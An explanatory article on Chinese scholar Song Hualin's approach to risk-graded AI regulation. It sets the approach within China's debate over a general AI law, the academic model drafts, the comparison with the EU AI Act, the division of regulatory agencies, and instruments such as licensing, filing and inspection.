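# Song Hualin on how a Chinese AI law should regulate by risk

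## What was China debating when Song Hualin wrote about an AI law?

China has no national statute on artificial intelligence. Its regulators have written separate rules for uses such as recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, and since 2023 the government has promised something broader, though the wording of that promise has changed. Legal scholars have since argued over what a general AI law should contain and whether the country needs one yet. Much of the argument concerns risk-based regulation, in which a company's duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm its system may cause. Song Hualin (宋华琳), an administrative law scholar at Nankai University in Tianjin, has written about how to build such a law.

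Song Hualin worked on drug and food regulation before turning to AI. Nankai University's *Song Hualin* (2016), a profile with later additions, lists him as professor and vice dean of the law school, working on administrative law, government regulation, health law and network information law. He received his doctorate from Zhejiang University in 2006, won a national prize for a monograph on drug administration law and another award for research on food safety standards, and holds a research post at an institute for China's AI development strategy. The profile lists no article on AI. His main one is probably 人工智能立法中的规制结构设计 ("The design of regulatory structure in AI legislation"), in the *Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law* for 2024. Regulatory structure means who regulates, what they regulate and which instruments they use. No accessible copy, abstract or account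 of the article confirms those details or its thesis, so Song's position in the dispute over one general law remains unknown.

### The rules already in force

By the end of August 2023, Chinese agencies had three sets of AI rules in force. The oldest, which took effect in March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. It applies to news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings, online shopping and systems that make dispatch decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), a guide for companies from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. They may not use a customer's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also file it with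 the authorities and carry out a security assessment.

Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. They extend the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology as well as those that run the service. Rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, after officials heavily revised the draft, according to the *Forum* (2023) of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Providers must act against discrimination at every stage from designing the algorithm to running the service, respect intellectual property, and make their output more accurate and reliable. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* treats the measures as a case of fragmented supervision, since eight kinds of government department, from the internet regulator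 to the press authorities, can each oversee the same services.

All of these are departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies issue themselves. They rank below the statutes passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee. In 2023, several statutes already applied to AI indirectly, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but none was specifically about AI.

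Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, looked outside the internet at self-driving cars and AI in finance. They found that regulators there started with local pilot projects, then turned the results into national standards. The agencies have kept adding their own rules during the debate over a statute. In April 2026 alone, they finished rules on ethics review of AI research and on AI companions.

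### From a promised bill to "comprehensive legislation"

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards an AI law. The announcement, which DigiChina called quiet, was one line in the annual legislative plan for 2023 about a draft being prepared for the NPC Standing Committee. The 2024 plan repeated it.

Scholars published their own drafts before the official text appeared. In August 2023 a group working on a project about the state of AI ethics review in China at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, released what is now known as the Model Law. The title page of DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) labels it "Expert Suggestion Draft", version 1.0. By 2024 there was a version 2.0 and a rival text, the Scholars' Draft, from a group at China University of Political Science and Law. The lead author of the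 rival draft was Zhang Linghan, a law professor there who also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Neither text has legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Both are proposals to the legislature, useful mainly as evidence of what well-placed academics thought a bill should contain.

The two drafts still changed the mood. That year a Beihang University journal ran a symposium, *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with contributors from both institutions. Its editors wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the aims, structure and specific rules were all still in serious dispute. Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) went further in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* ("Choosing a model for China's AI legislation"), arguing that because the State Council had put the law in its plan,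 research should move on from whether to legislate to how. If Song's article does date from 2024, he wrote it when a bill looked closest.

Then the bill dropped out of the plan. For 2025 the State Council undertook only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI", and the NPC repeated its call from the previous year for "legislative projects" on that theme. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, saw this as an apparent step back and concluded that nobody was in a rush. Zhang Linghan disagreed in essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*. She argued that legislative plans are not rigid and that the new phrase referred to broader work. Lawmakers would write AI into laws already under revision, such as the road traffic law for assisted driving, pass small rules quickly for particular problems, and build up to comprehensive legislation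 later.

Zhang had her own draft under discussion and some reason to read the wording favourably, but the plans of 11 May 2026 partly support her reading. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, together with laws on shared inputs such as data, computing power and algorithms. The Standing Committee was more cautious. According to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Put encouraging innovation and supporting development first"), it told the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. The word "comprehensive" is stronger than anything in the 2025 plans, but the commitment is still weaker than in 2023, when a named bill was supposed to go to the legislature.

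Later statements also favoured legislation. On 31 July IT之家 (IThome) reported in the headline of *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, would speed up the "AI Law". The remarks under the headline are about monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, so it is weak evidence for a bill under that name. Firmer evidence came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, told a press conference that China would review its experience in governing AI and speed up work on "fundamental, comprehensive" legislation, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Caixin also noted that no national AI statute yet existed. By early December 2026 the government had still published no draft.

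Scholars at Nanjing University released a third academic proposal in April 2026, and Caixin reported another, from Zhejiang University, in October. Local legislatures have moved faster than the national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI industry laws in 2022. The state news magazine Outlook (瞭望) reported in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local AI legislation scouts the way") that by October 2026 Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills at first reading, Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had put drafts out for comment.

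### One general law now, or sectoral rules first?

People in this dispute disagree about when China should pass an AI law and how much the law can usefully settle while the technology is still changing. Few of them think China should never pass one.

In Zhang (2024), *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"), Zhang Linghan argues for a general AI law. She starts from competition between states over both technology and rules, and argues that the law must serve purposes abroad as well as at home. She thinks China should have a law even though AI's direction is uncertain, and that uncertainty is why she proposes a statute of general provisions (总则式). It would set the aims and basic institutions, with promoting development as the goal and people as the measure, and leave the detail to be added in stages.

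Several other proposals have a similar structure. Hu and Hong want a basic law supplemented by an industry promotion law and a law on technical standards. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), recommend general provisions followed by specific ones, so that a rule can apply to everybody and still fit a particular industry. The Nanjing draft takes the idea furthest. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for the two earlier drafts, and it deliberately leaves detail to agency rules, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel statutes: a basic law, one on risk, one on innovation and one on the state's own use of AI.

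Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trust"), makes a different argument for legislating. Wang argues that China's existing provisions are scattered and lack a common purpose, so they leave some conduct unregulated and regulate other conduct twice. Wang proposes a dedicated statute whose declared aim is public trust in AI. The criticism is more convincing than the remedy, because a declared purpose would help judges and officials interpret the rules but would not by itself determine which of eight departments handles a case.

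Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic problems of AI legislation") that the time is not fully ripe for a unified AI law, for three reasons (Mei, 2025). Legislative thinking has not yet changed as much as AI demands. Law responds to technology late, and only within limits. And a unified statute for a new technical field should be both new and systematic, so it needs its own subject matter. Mei proposes two foundations for that subject matter, which develop together: deep-learning algorithms and the relation between humans and machines.

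Mei's requirement is much harder to meet than Zhang's. A law of general provisions can begin from aims and principles, but Mei wants jurists to say first what is legally distinctive about AI. Chinese agencies have regulated algorithms since 2022 without such a theory, but they did so through narrow rules that officials could rewrite. Mei objects to a unified code because a wrong idea of AI would affect every chapter.

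Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, raises a more practical objection. He told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China's path is to legislate field by field first and to write a unified AI law once conditions allow. He gave three reasons. First, the small, fast rules have worked on the problems they addressed. Second, AI's uses differ so much between industries that sectoral rules fit better, while a comprehensive law may end up as empty principles. Third, the eventual drafters will be able to learn from court cases, local laws and legislative experiments. When the time comes for a unified law, Zhi would want lawmakers to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules and their enforcement are working.

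Zhi's second ground is the stronger one, because a statute of general provisions consists largely of principles. Zhang (2024) answers that the institutions can be filled in step by step. Whether that is good enough depends on what effect the principles have in the meantime, which is a further worry for the sceptics. Zhou Hanhua (2024), in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("On the positioning of China's AI legislation"), wrote that China should stay flexible and take small steps, since the damage from a one-size-fits-all law is hard to reverse. Two state media articles in April 2026 similarly described a systematic law as too rigid for a technology moving this fast. Zhou and Zhi both work at CASS, the academy that produced the Model Law, so its draft is poor evidence of a settled view there.

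Zhang's and Zhi's positions have moved closer in practice. In *Progressive AI regulation*, an article for *China Daily*, Zhang (2026) presented quick, targeted responses to concrete problems as the distinguishing feature of China's approach, ahead of any single overarching law. Zhi wants to move the filing, transparency and security-assessment systems from agency rules into higher-ranking legislation. Dai Xin of Peking University, in the same Legal Daily interview, asked for something close to general provisions. He wanted legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out which values everyone in the industry must attend to, and who decides what by which procedure.

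The local laws somewhat weaken the case for putting sectoral laws first. They are the kind of experiment Zhi hopes for, and the drafts agree on a good deal. But lawyers and local officials told Outlook that local laws cannot settle who is liable when AI causes harm, what rights citizens have against it, or how regulators should cooperate across regions. They want the national legislature to move faster on those questions. Zhi also lists liability among the problems China should fix in the next three to five years.

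## How should the law grade AI by risk, and what should it take from the EU AI Act?

Song Hualin (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* ("Bringing risk grading and classification under the rule of law"), explains how a legislature should grade risks, including who should set the grades, by what criteria and with what consequences. The article is about regulation generally and draws mostly on food, medicines, mines and infectious disease, with AI as an occasional example. It contains no list of high-risk AI systems, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

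### How Song would build the grades

Song treats risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. He gives two reasons for grading it. The first is proportionality, the public-law principle that a measure must serve its purpose, restrict rights no more than necessary and do more good than harm, so only a serious risk justifies heavy restrictions. The second is that regulators have too little money and too few staff to treat every risk alike. Song warns them against regulating at any cost, which misdirects resources and restricts companies without good reason.

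Song divides the work between the legislature and the ministries. Grades determine how far the state may interfere with people's property and livelihoods, so he wants a statute to set the framework, and to be more specific where the interference is greater. But he thinks the statute should use open terms that ministries then make precise, because most knowledge about new technology is provisional. His model is Article 36 of the Biosafety Law, which sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk according to the danger to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. It requires the science, health and agriculture ministries to write, adjust and publish the detailed standards. Under this model, ministries could revise the grades for AI without going back to the legislature.

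That gives officials a lot of power, and Song acknowledges that they would not use it in a purely technical way. A grading system moves the important choices from on-site inspectors to the people who write the criteria. They must decide how safe is safe enough, and they cannot settle that by science alone. He would therefore make them follow the State Council's procedure for major administrative decisions, with public participation and expert review.

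Risk is usually graded into three levels, and Song thinks this works well. Finer divisions may be less accurate, because risk is uncertain, and they make it harder to match duties to grades. He accepts other numbers where the subject calls for them. Chinese law, for example, has two classes of veterinary medicine, four of genetically modified organisms and five of radioactive sources.

Song does not say whether the law should grade AI by the technology, its use or its provider, but his general criteria for grading risk cover more than one of these. Static factors, such as a product's inherent danger, the size of the business and the kind of customer, mostly affect how bad the harm would be. Dynamic factors, such as a company's internal controls, the quality of its staff and its record of violations, affect how likely the harm is. If a ministry applied both to AI, two companies selling similar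 systems could get different grades. Song describes a similar approach in the Netherlands, where the food regulator grades businesses by colour based on their last two years of inspections. It visits green businesses every two years and amber ones every year, while red ones face strict supervision or closure.

The regulator then has to weight the factors. China's scoring system for underground mines gives up to 30 points for inherent risk, 30 for safety equipment, 25 for safety management, 15 for the quality of the workforce and 12 for positive incentives. Song reads such weights as showing the regulator's priorities. Giving more weight to internal management, for example, pushes companies to improve it. He adds that, legally, a regulator that gives one factor far too much or too little weight has exercised its discretion improperly.

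Song would match legal duties to the risk grade, with licences and bans for the highest risks, and filing, disclosure and companies' own controls for the lowest. Inspections would concentrate on riskier activities, and some low risks would face no administrative regulation. His AI example is the local AI industry laws of Shanghai and Shenzhen, which favour disclosure for medium- and low-risk products.

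### What the EU Act does, and what Song takes from it

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the obvious foreign comparison. When Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat published *Regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union and the Mainland* (2025), the EU and mainland China were the only major economies with dedicated laws on AI applications, and only the EU's law covered all uses. Article 1, in Ding Xiaodong's Chinese translation of the Act (2024), lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and separate rules for general-purpose models. Commentators usually describe the Act as having four levels of risk, in addition to the rules for general-purpose models.

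The EU AI Act's top tier consists of practices that Article 5 prohibits, including certain kinds of social scoring and, with medical and safety exceptions, software that infers people's emotions at work. High-risk systems come next. Some are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under existing EU law. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as machinery, toys and recreational craft (Delilegal's bilingual edition of the annexes, 2024). Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits or the work of courts. Providers must manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

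Below that, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake must disclose it. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, pose minimal risk and are subject to almost no new duties.

General-purpose models don't fit a scheme based on use, because a developer cannot know everything customers will do with a model. The Act therefore regulates the models directly. Developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

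As enacted, the Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in the 2024 text may no longer hold.

Song uses the Act mainly to show that grading AI by risk includes value judgements, a point for which he cites his 2024 article. He writes that the EU treats biometrics, public benefits, credit scoring and AI in the courts as high-risk because these uses affect dignity, privacy, social security, equality and access to a remedy. In the 2025 article, he neither recommends that China copy the Act's categories nor rejects any of them.

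Song's general comments on drafting are relevant to Annex III, though he doesn't make the connection himself. A law can define grades by a general clause, such as the degree of danger to health, or by a list of named items. Song likes lists because they are clear, easy to apply and leave local officials less discretion. China grades chemicals that can be made into drugs this way, with 12 substances in the first class, five in the second and six in the third. But lists are hard to change and can stop officials from responding to an unusual case. The EU has reduced that problem by letting the Commission amend the uses in Annex III within criteria set by the Act, which is close to the division of labour that Song recommends.

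### The negative list and critical AI

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) has two levels of regulation. Under Article 23, products and services on a "negative list" need a permit, and all others need only a filing. The draft does not include the list. A national AI authority would lead in writing it and would update it periodically. Under Article 29, a permit holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. The grade therefore depends partly on use, although the list covers products and services.

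The criteria in Article 23 are not fully suited to AI. The authority must consider how important a system is to economic and social development, and what harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and used it. One would ask the same questions about a database or a power station. But many of the harms that worry people about AI come from systems that nobody has attacked and that are working as their developers intended. The article mentions individual rights only as something that an attack or misuse might damage.

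The Scholars' Draft instead creates a special category for "critical AI" (关键人工智能). AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the draft's compliance and supervision rules give this category special attention. But much of the draft's protection also applies to other AI. In the translation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Article 9 requires developers and providers in general to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision. Articles 33 to 35 give people rights to information, privacy and explanation whether or not the system is critical.

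Both Chinese drafts put more duties on ordinary systems than the EU AI Act does. A harmless product would need a filing under the Model Law and human supervision under the Scholars' Draft, whereas the EU Act would mostly not regulate it. Song's principle that some low risks need no administrative regulation is closer to the EU's position.

### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their applications, and an employer interviews only the top ten. A woman ranked fortieth suspects that the software marks down career breaks.

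In the EU this software is high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do only narrow preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as software that ranks candidates normally does. The vendor must therefore meet the high-risk requirements before selling it. The employer must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. The rejected woman can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision if the decision significantly affected her. Wolfgang Däubler (2024), in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* ("The EU AI Act: background, main content and assessment"), notes that duties towards applicants and employees depend on whether a system is high-risk, and that a tool for analysing employees' emotions may fall under the bans. Adding a feature to hiring software could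 therefore make it prohibited.

Under the Model Law, the vendor would need a permit if the AI authority had put hiring software on its list, which does not yet exist. Otherwise, the vendor would only need to make a filing. The criteria make a listing doubtful, since the woman's complaint is about how the software normally works. Article 8 would still forbid unreasonable differential treatment. Article 36 gives "AI users" a right to an explanation when a product greatly affects individuals' interests, but here the employer is using the software. Unless the law also counts the applicant as a user, she may have no right to an explanation.

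The Scholars' Draft, by Zhang and colleagues, would help her more. Article 35 gives rights to anyone whose interests an AI product may significantly affect, so she could demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and ask for a new one with human participation. But she would have to make her request to the AI provider, which may be the vendor rather than the employer who turned her down. Article 32 requires developers and providers to avoid discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity and economic capacity, but it does not name disability, an obvious concern in hiring.

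Song does not discuss hiring software, and his method does not fix its grade in advance. A ministry following it would probably count the effect on equality and the number of applicants as static factors, and the vendor's testing and complaint record as dynamic ones. Given his explanation of the EU's list, the effect on equality supports a high grade. But a vendor with good controls might get a lower one, which would be hard to explain to an applicant whom its software had treated unfairly. If China used his scheme for AI, it would need a minimum grade for uses that affect basic rights, whatever the vendor's record.

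### Objections to grading

Some Chinese scholars think risk is the wrong basis for the law. Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), argues that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing them lets harm occur. As a law on science, Lin wants an AI law to respect researchers' autonomy and remove obstacles to development. As a law on applications, it should create new rights that courts and officials can adapt to each setting, and use sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

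Song concedes much of the first point. He says many factors are hard to classify, and a limited set of grades can become another form of the uniform regulation that grading was meant to replace. Companies may also neglect dangers that the indicators don't measure. He proposes better indicators, drawn from scientific consensus and fieldwork, and standards that ministries can revise. This works for hiring software, since an auditor can compare how often it shortlists men and women with similar records, but it works less well for a general-purpose model whose uses are still unknown. Lin's sandboxes have the same difficulty, because somebody must decide which products are safe enough to enter one.

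The two disagree more deeply on the second point. Song holds that the state cannot and should not remove every risk, so it must choose which ones to tolerate. Some systems that the law grades as acceptable will therefore hurt people. Lin would give those people new rights. Song says in his conclusion that regulators should combine public-law and private-law tools. The weakest part of his reply is that he does not say what a person harmed by a low-risk system could claim.

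Ding Xiaodong, the Renmin University professor who translated the Act, also criticises it. Ding (2024), in *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of AI risks"), finds the EU's classification partly reasonable, but its grading unscientific and rigid, and its treatment of large models not entirely sound. He attributes these problems to the attempt to regulate all AI risks in one way. He argues that China should regulate AI in context, through the organisations that use it or the products that contain it. He would regulate AI systems themselves and their providers only to protect national security and major public safety, and otherwise rely on self-regulation. He would also treat public authorities differently from businesses, and deal with commercial risks mainly through tort claims after harm occurs.

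The EU already grades many systems by context, since Annex III lists uses. Ding's criticism applies to the next step, where hiring software and border-control software face broadly the same requirements. His own remedy is harder to use for the rejected job applicant. If the employer is a private company, she would mostly have to sue, and she may never learn that software ranked her, let alone why. Tort law works better for a crash involving a self-driving car, where the victim at least knows what happened.

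Xu Wei and Zhang Limei take a middle position. They also draw on the EU's experience, but list rigid regulation among the faults of China's present approach and want controls to vary with the setting. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, goes further and argues that a law built only around lists of risks may lose touch with how the technology develops. It blames public anxiety for the tendency to treat AI as one uniform thing and every risk as if it would arrive at once. Grading is meant to prevent this, so the criticism applies better to a fixed list than to the regular revision Song proposes.

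The EU approach also has defenders in China. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) ("Tiered governance of AI under the risk-reduction principle") praises the Act for matching duties to risk, and says China has the idea of graded governance but still lacks concrete rules. It proposes a dedicated law with proportionate grades, plus sandboxes that exempt companies from some duties while they innovate. These exemptions would partly address concerns about the Act's burden on small companies. Däubler warns that the Act may overburden very small firms and that its vague provisions will be difficult to implement. Wang Yi reports similar criticism that strict grading makes it harder for smaller companies to innovate. A sandbox helps a start-up during testing, but the start-up still has to meet the full duties when it begins to sell.

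Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, made a broader criticism in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argued that risk regulation handles measurable problems best, presents policy choices as technical ones, and tends to fix a technology when it may be better to ask whether to use it at all. It also usually does not compensate victims. Song agrees that grading risks involves policy choices, so he wants the public to participate. He keeps bans available for the worst risks, but neither public participation nor bans would compensate people who are harmed.

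Song also warns that regulators who concentrate on high and medium risks may lose sight of low ones. Companies may then relax their controls, and small risks can accumulate into a systemic one. For example, one small employer that ranks job applicants with a biased tool does limited damage, but if hundreds of employers buy the same tool, it may reject the same people everywhere. Song would keep light measures, such as guidance, reporting and occasional inspections, for low-risk activities. To catch cases like this hiring example, the reports would have to show how many employers use each tool, because no single employer's risk would look high.

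## Which agencies should regulate AI, and with which instruments?

Seven agencies with very different jobs jointly issued China's measures on generative AI in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had published a draft on its own that April. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), Kawashima Fujio (2025) of Kobe University describes the draft as strongly controlling and the joint text as a sudden turn towards innovation.

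| Agency | What it controls |
|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithm filings and much of data protection |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and major investment, including computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Education | Schools and universities |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State research programmes and research ethics |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms licences, and policy for the hardware and software industries |
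| Ministry of Public Security | Policing, cybercrime and the security grading of computer networks |
| National Radio and Television Administration | Broadcasting and online video programmes |

The text may be milder partly because planning, science and industry officials are expected to promote growth. But companies had already been able to comment on the draft by then, and they may have influenced the change as much as the officials did.

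The measures put none of the seven agencies in overall charge. Each supervises AI services under its existing powers, as do the press authorities, which did not sign the measures. In practice, the CAC usually acts first. The Hong Kong law firm Haldanes (2024) noted that the CAC was taking charge of many new issues with a digital connection, such as data and privacy. Agencies have also continued to make rules jointly. A University of Cologne blog reports that the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on AI companions in April 2026.

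Xu and Zhang accept that specialised agencies know their own fields, but they compare dividing regulation among them to "nine dragons governing the waters", a Chinese idiom for too many authorities in charge of one thing. Agencies write overlapping rules to extend their powers and pass difficult tasks to one another when a problem crosses their boundaries. Xu and Zhang also point out that officials know less than companies about flaws in the technology, and that reorganising the ministries would not change this.

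### What Song's approach implies for the agencies

In his 2025 article, Song wants the statute to name the body that writes the detailed grading criteria and to list the factors it must consider. He does not choose between a new AI agency, a lead agency and coordination among existing agencies. In one of his examples, the drug regulator alone classifies cosmetics by their claimed effects, where on the body they are used, their form and their users. In another, the Biosafety Law divides the job among several ministries. The biosafety model is closer to AI, which also crosses many ministries' fields, but it works only if the statute assigns each ministry its tasks.

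Song also argues for consulting experts and the public because no institution can have all the information and expertise needed to deal with risk. This reasoning would apply to a single AI regulator as much as to seven agencies. Under the medical device rules, for example, the regulator must hear from manufacturers, sellers, industry associations and the organisations that use the devices when it sets or changes product classes. A similar rule for AI would bring in the hospitals, banks and schools that buy systems as well as the companies that build them. It would also give large developers, who have more technical information than the other participants, a chance to argue for lower risk grades.

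Song proposes no formal division of powers between central and local government, but in most of his examples a central body defines the grades and local officials apply them. In December 2024, the General Office of the State Council told ministries to set up graded inspection systems for their own fields by June 2025. If AI were regulated this way, a national body would decide how risky hiring software is, and city officials would decide which vendors to inspect.

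Xu and Zhang would give local governments a larger role. They want a national AI authority to coordinate and guide, while local governments set the duties of each industry's regulators, who would then write detailed rules. This could be awkward for software companies, which sell the same product everywhere. If two provinces wrote different rules for the same loan-scoring system, the vendor would have to follow the stricter one or build two versions.

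### One AI regulator or many?

According to Legal 500, the Model Law would create a dedicated AI regulator. A later version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, keeps the negative list and attaches licensing and a registry to it, so a developer of listed AI would know which office to apply to.

The category of critical AI in the Scholars' Draft would help officials concentrate on a few important systems. But a critical system in a hospital or bank would still have a health or financial regulator, so the category alone cannot prevent overlap between regulators.

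The EU divides the work according to what is being regulated. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union. National authorities supervise most AI systems in use, and financial supervisors generally do so for the banks they already oversee. A European AI Board, with a representative from each member state, coordinates their work. Xu and Zhang see the two levels of government as a lesson for China, though they accept that Chinese provinces are nothing like member states. The division between models and uses seems the more useful lesson, because nearly every use already has a ministry, while a model that writes code, answers medical questions and drafts contracts doesn't naturally fall under any of them.

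A single regulator could pool scarce engineers, give companies one set of rules and be accountable when supervision fails. It would also address Wang Yi's complaint about gaps and duplication. But much of the danger comes from how AI is used rather than from the technology itself. The harm from a missed tumour, for example, depends on what the doctor does next, and an AI agency would have to hire its own clinicians or rely on the health ministry's. This is why Ding's proposal to regulate AI through the industries that use it needs strong sector regulators. A single agency may also focus only on its own mission, and the draft that the CAC issued alone in April 2023 is limited evidence of this.

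Xu and Zhang's design, which combines a national authority with sector regulators, is the most plausible of these for China. It would reduce overlap only if the national authority could overrule a ministry, and they do not say that it could.

### Licences and bans

Song arranges regulatory instruments by how much they restrict people. He borrows the idea of a regulatory pyramid, in which officials start with persuasion and move up to harsher measures when the milder ones fail. But he gives more weight to precaution where harm may be irreversible, so that the state acts before anything goes wrong. Under the pyramid alone, officials would start with persuasion even for a very dangerous product.

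A licence requires an applicant to satisfy the regulator before it starts an activity or sells a product. Song values licensing because it screens out unfit companies and products at the start. Chinese law already requires licences for activities classed as high-risk, such as diving and other adventure tourism, and for packaging that touches food. The Administrative Licensing Law allows licences for products that directly concern public safety, health, life or property and that officials need to check against technical standards. Some AI would easily fit that description, though a chatbot that gives bad relationship advice would not. Because licensing restricts everyone in advance, including companies that would have caused no harm, Song reserves it for serious risks.

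Bans go further, and a regulator can impose them before a product reaches the market or after it has caused trouble. Song's examples include the ban on retail sale of the most strictly controlled psychiatric drugs and the closure of areas with the most serious animal diseases. He adds that if officials can trace the source of an infection and how it spreads, they should avoid sealing off everything. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator that had traced a fault to one version of a model should withdraw only that version.

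### Filing and disclosure

Filing (备案) requires a company to send the regulator documents about what it is doing. The regulator keeps them for later checks and can use them to supervise the activity from the start. Song likes filing because it gives the regulator information and helps with enforcement, while leaving companies more freedom than a licence would. His examples are low-risk medical devices and ordinary cosmetics.

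The Model Law offers only a permit or a filing, so much would depend on whether a system is put on the negative list. A system just outside the list would need no advance approval. Song's scheme has more steps, so a mistake about one grade would matter less.

China's existing AI filings demand more than the kind Song describes, because providers must also submit their security assessments for officials to examine. If officials can delay a launch until the report satisfies them, the filing works much like a licence. Ministries can create filing duties through their own rules but not licences, because the Administrative Licensing Law reserves the power to create licences mainly for statutes, State Council regulations and local legislation. An agency that wants control over launches therefore has a reason to use filings as a substitute for licences, and a national AI law would have to specify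 when officials may refuse a filing and how a company can appeal.

Disclosure rules require a business to tell customers about its products' price, ingredients or quality, for example, usually at the point of sale. They reduce the advantage sellers have over buyers and leave companies free to run their business as they choose. Song notes that genetically modified products on the official list must carry a label even if their risk is fairly low. Disclosure suits AI that people choose for themselves, such as a translation app, but does less for people who have no choice, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applications with software.

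### After the product is on sale

Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural features of China's AI governance policy"), analysed Chinese AI policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that they paid much more attention to the early stages than to the middle and later ones. The texts relied mainly on binding rules, and softer constraints were weak.

Song gives later supervision a larger role, mainly through inspection. Britain's health and safety regulator pioneered inspection by risk, he writes, and nearly all British regulators have had to grade their inspections since 2008. He thinks Chinese officials should in principle not inspect low-risk matters unless a superior orders it, the law requires it or someone reports a possible violation. They should check ordinary risks by random sampling and visit high-risk businesses more often.

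Song treats a small number of complaints as one sign of low risk. This works for restaurants, whose customers know when they have been ill, but it works badly for AI that makes decisions people don't see, because people who don't know that software rejected them won't complain about it. An AI regulator would also need test results and decision logs.

Technical standards can apply from the design stage onwards. Song counts standard-setting among the stronger instruments for high-risk activities, and he also sees standards as a way to turn vague legal terms into criteria officials can apply. For example, a 2024 national standard on data lists factors such as scale, precision and coverage for deciding how sensitive data is. For AI, a standard could specify how many errors a system may make and which groups a developer must test it on.

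For lower-risk activities, Song wants companies to regulate themselves first, with the state in support. Companies must still appoint qualified people to manage risk, set up a system for assessing and controlling it, and disclose what the law requires. Under China's rules for non-coal mines, for example, operators of the two safer grades of mine mostly manage themselves, and officials carry out random checks. Song argues that this approach costs less and makes businesses answer for their own operations.

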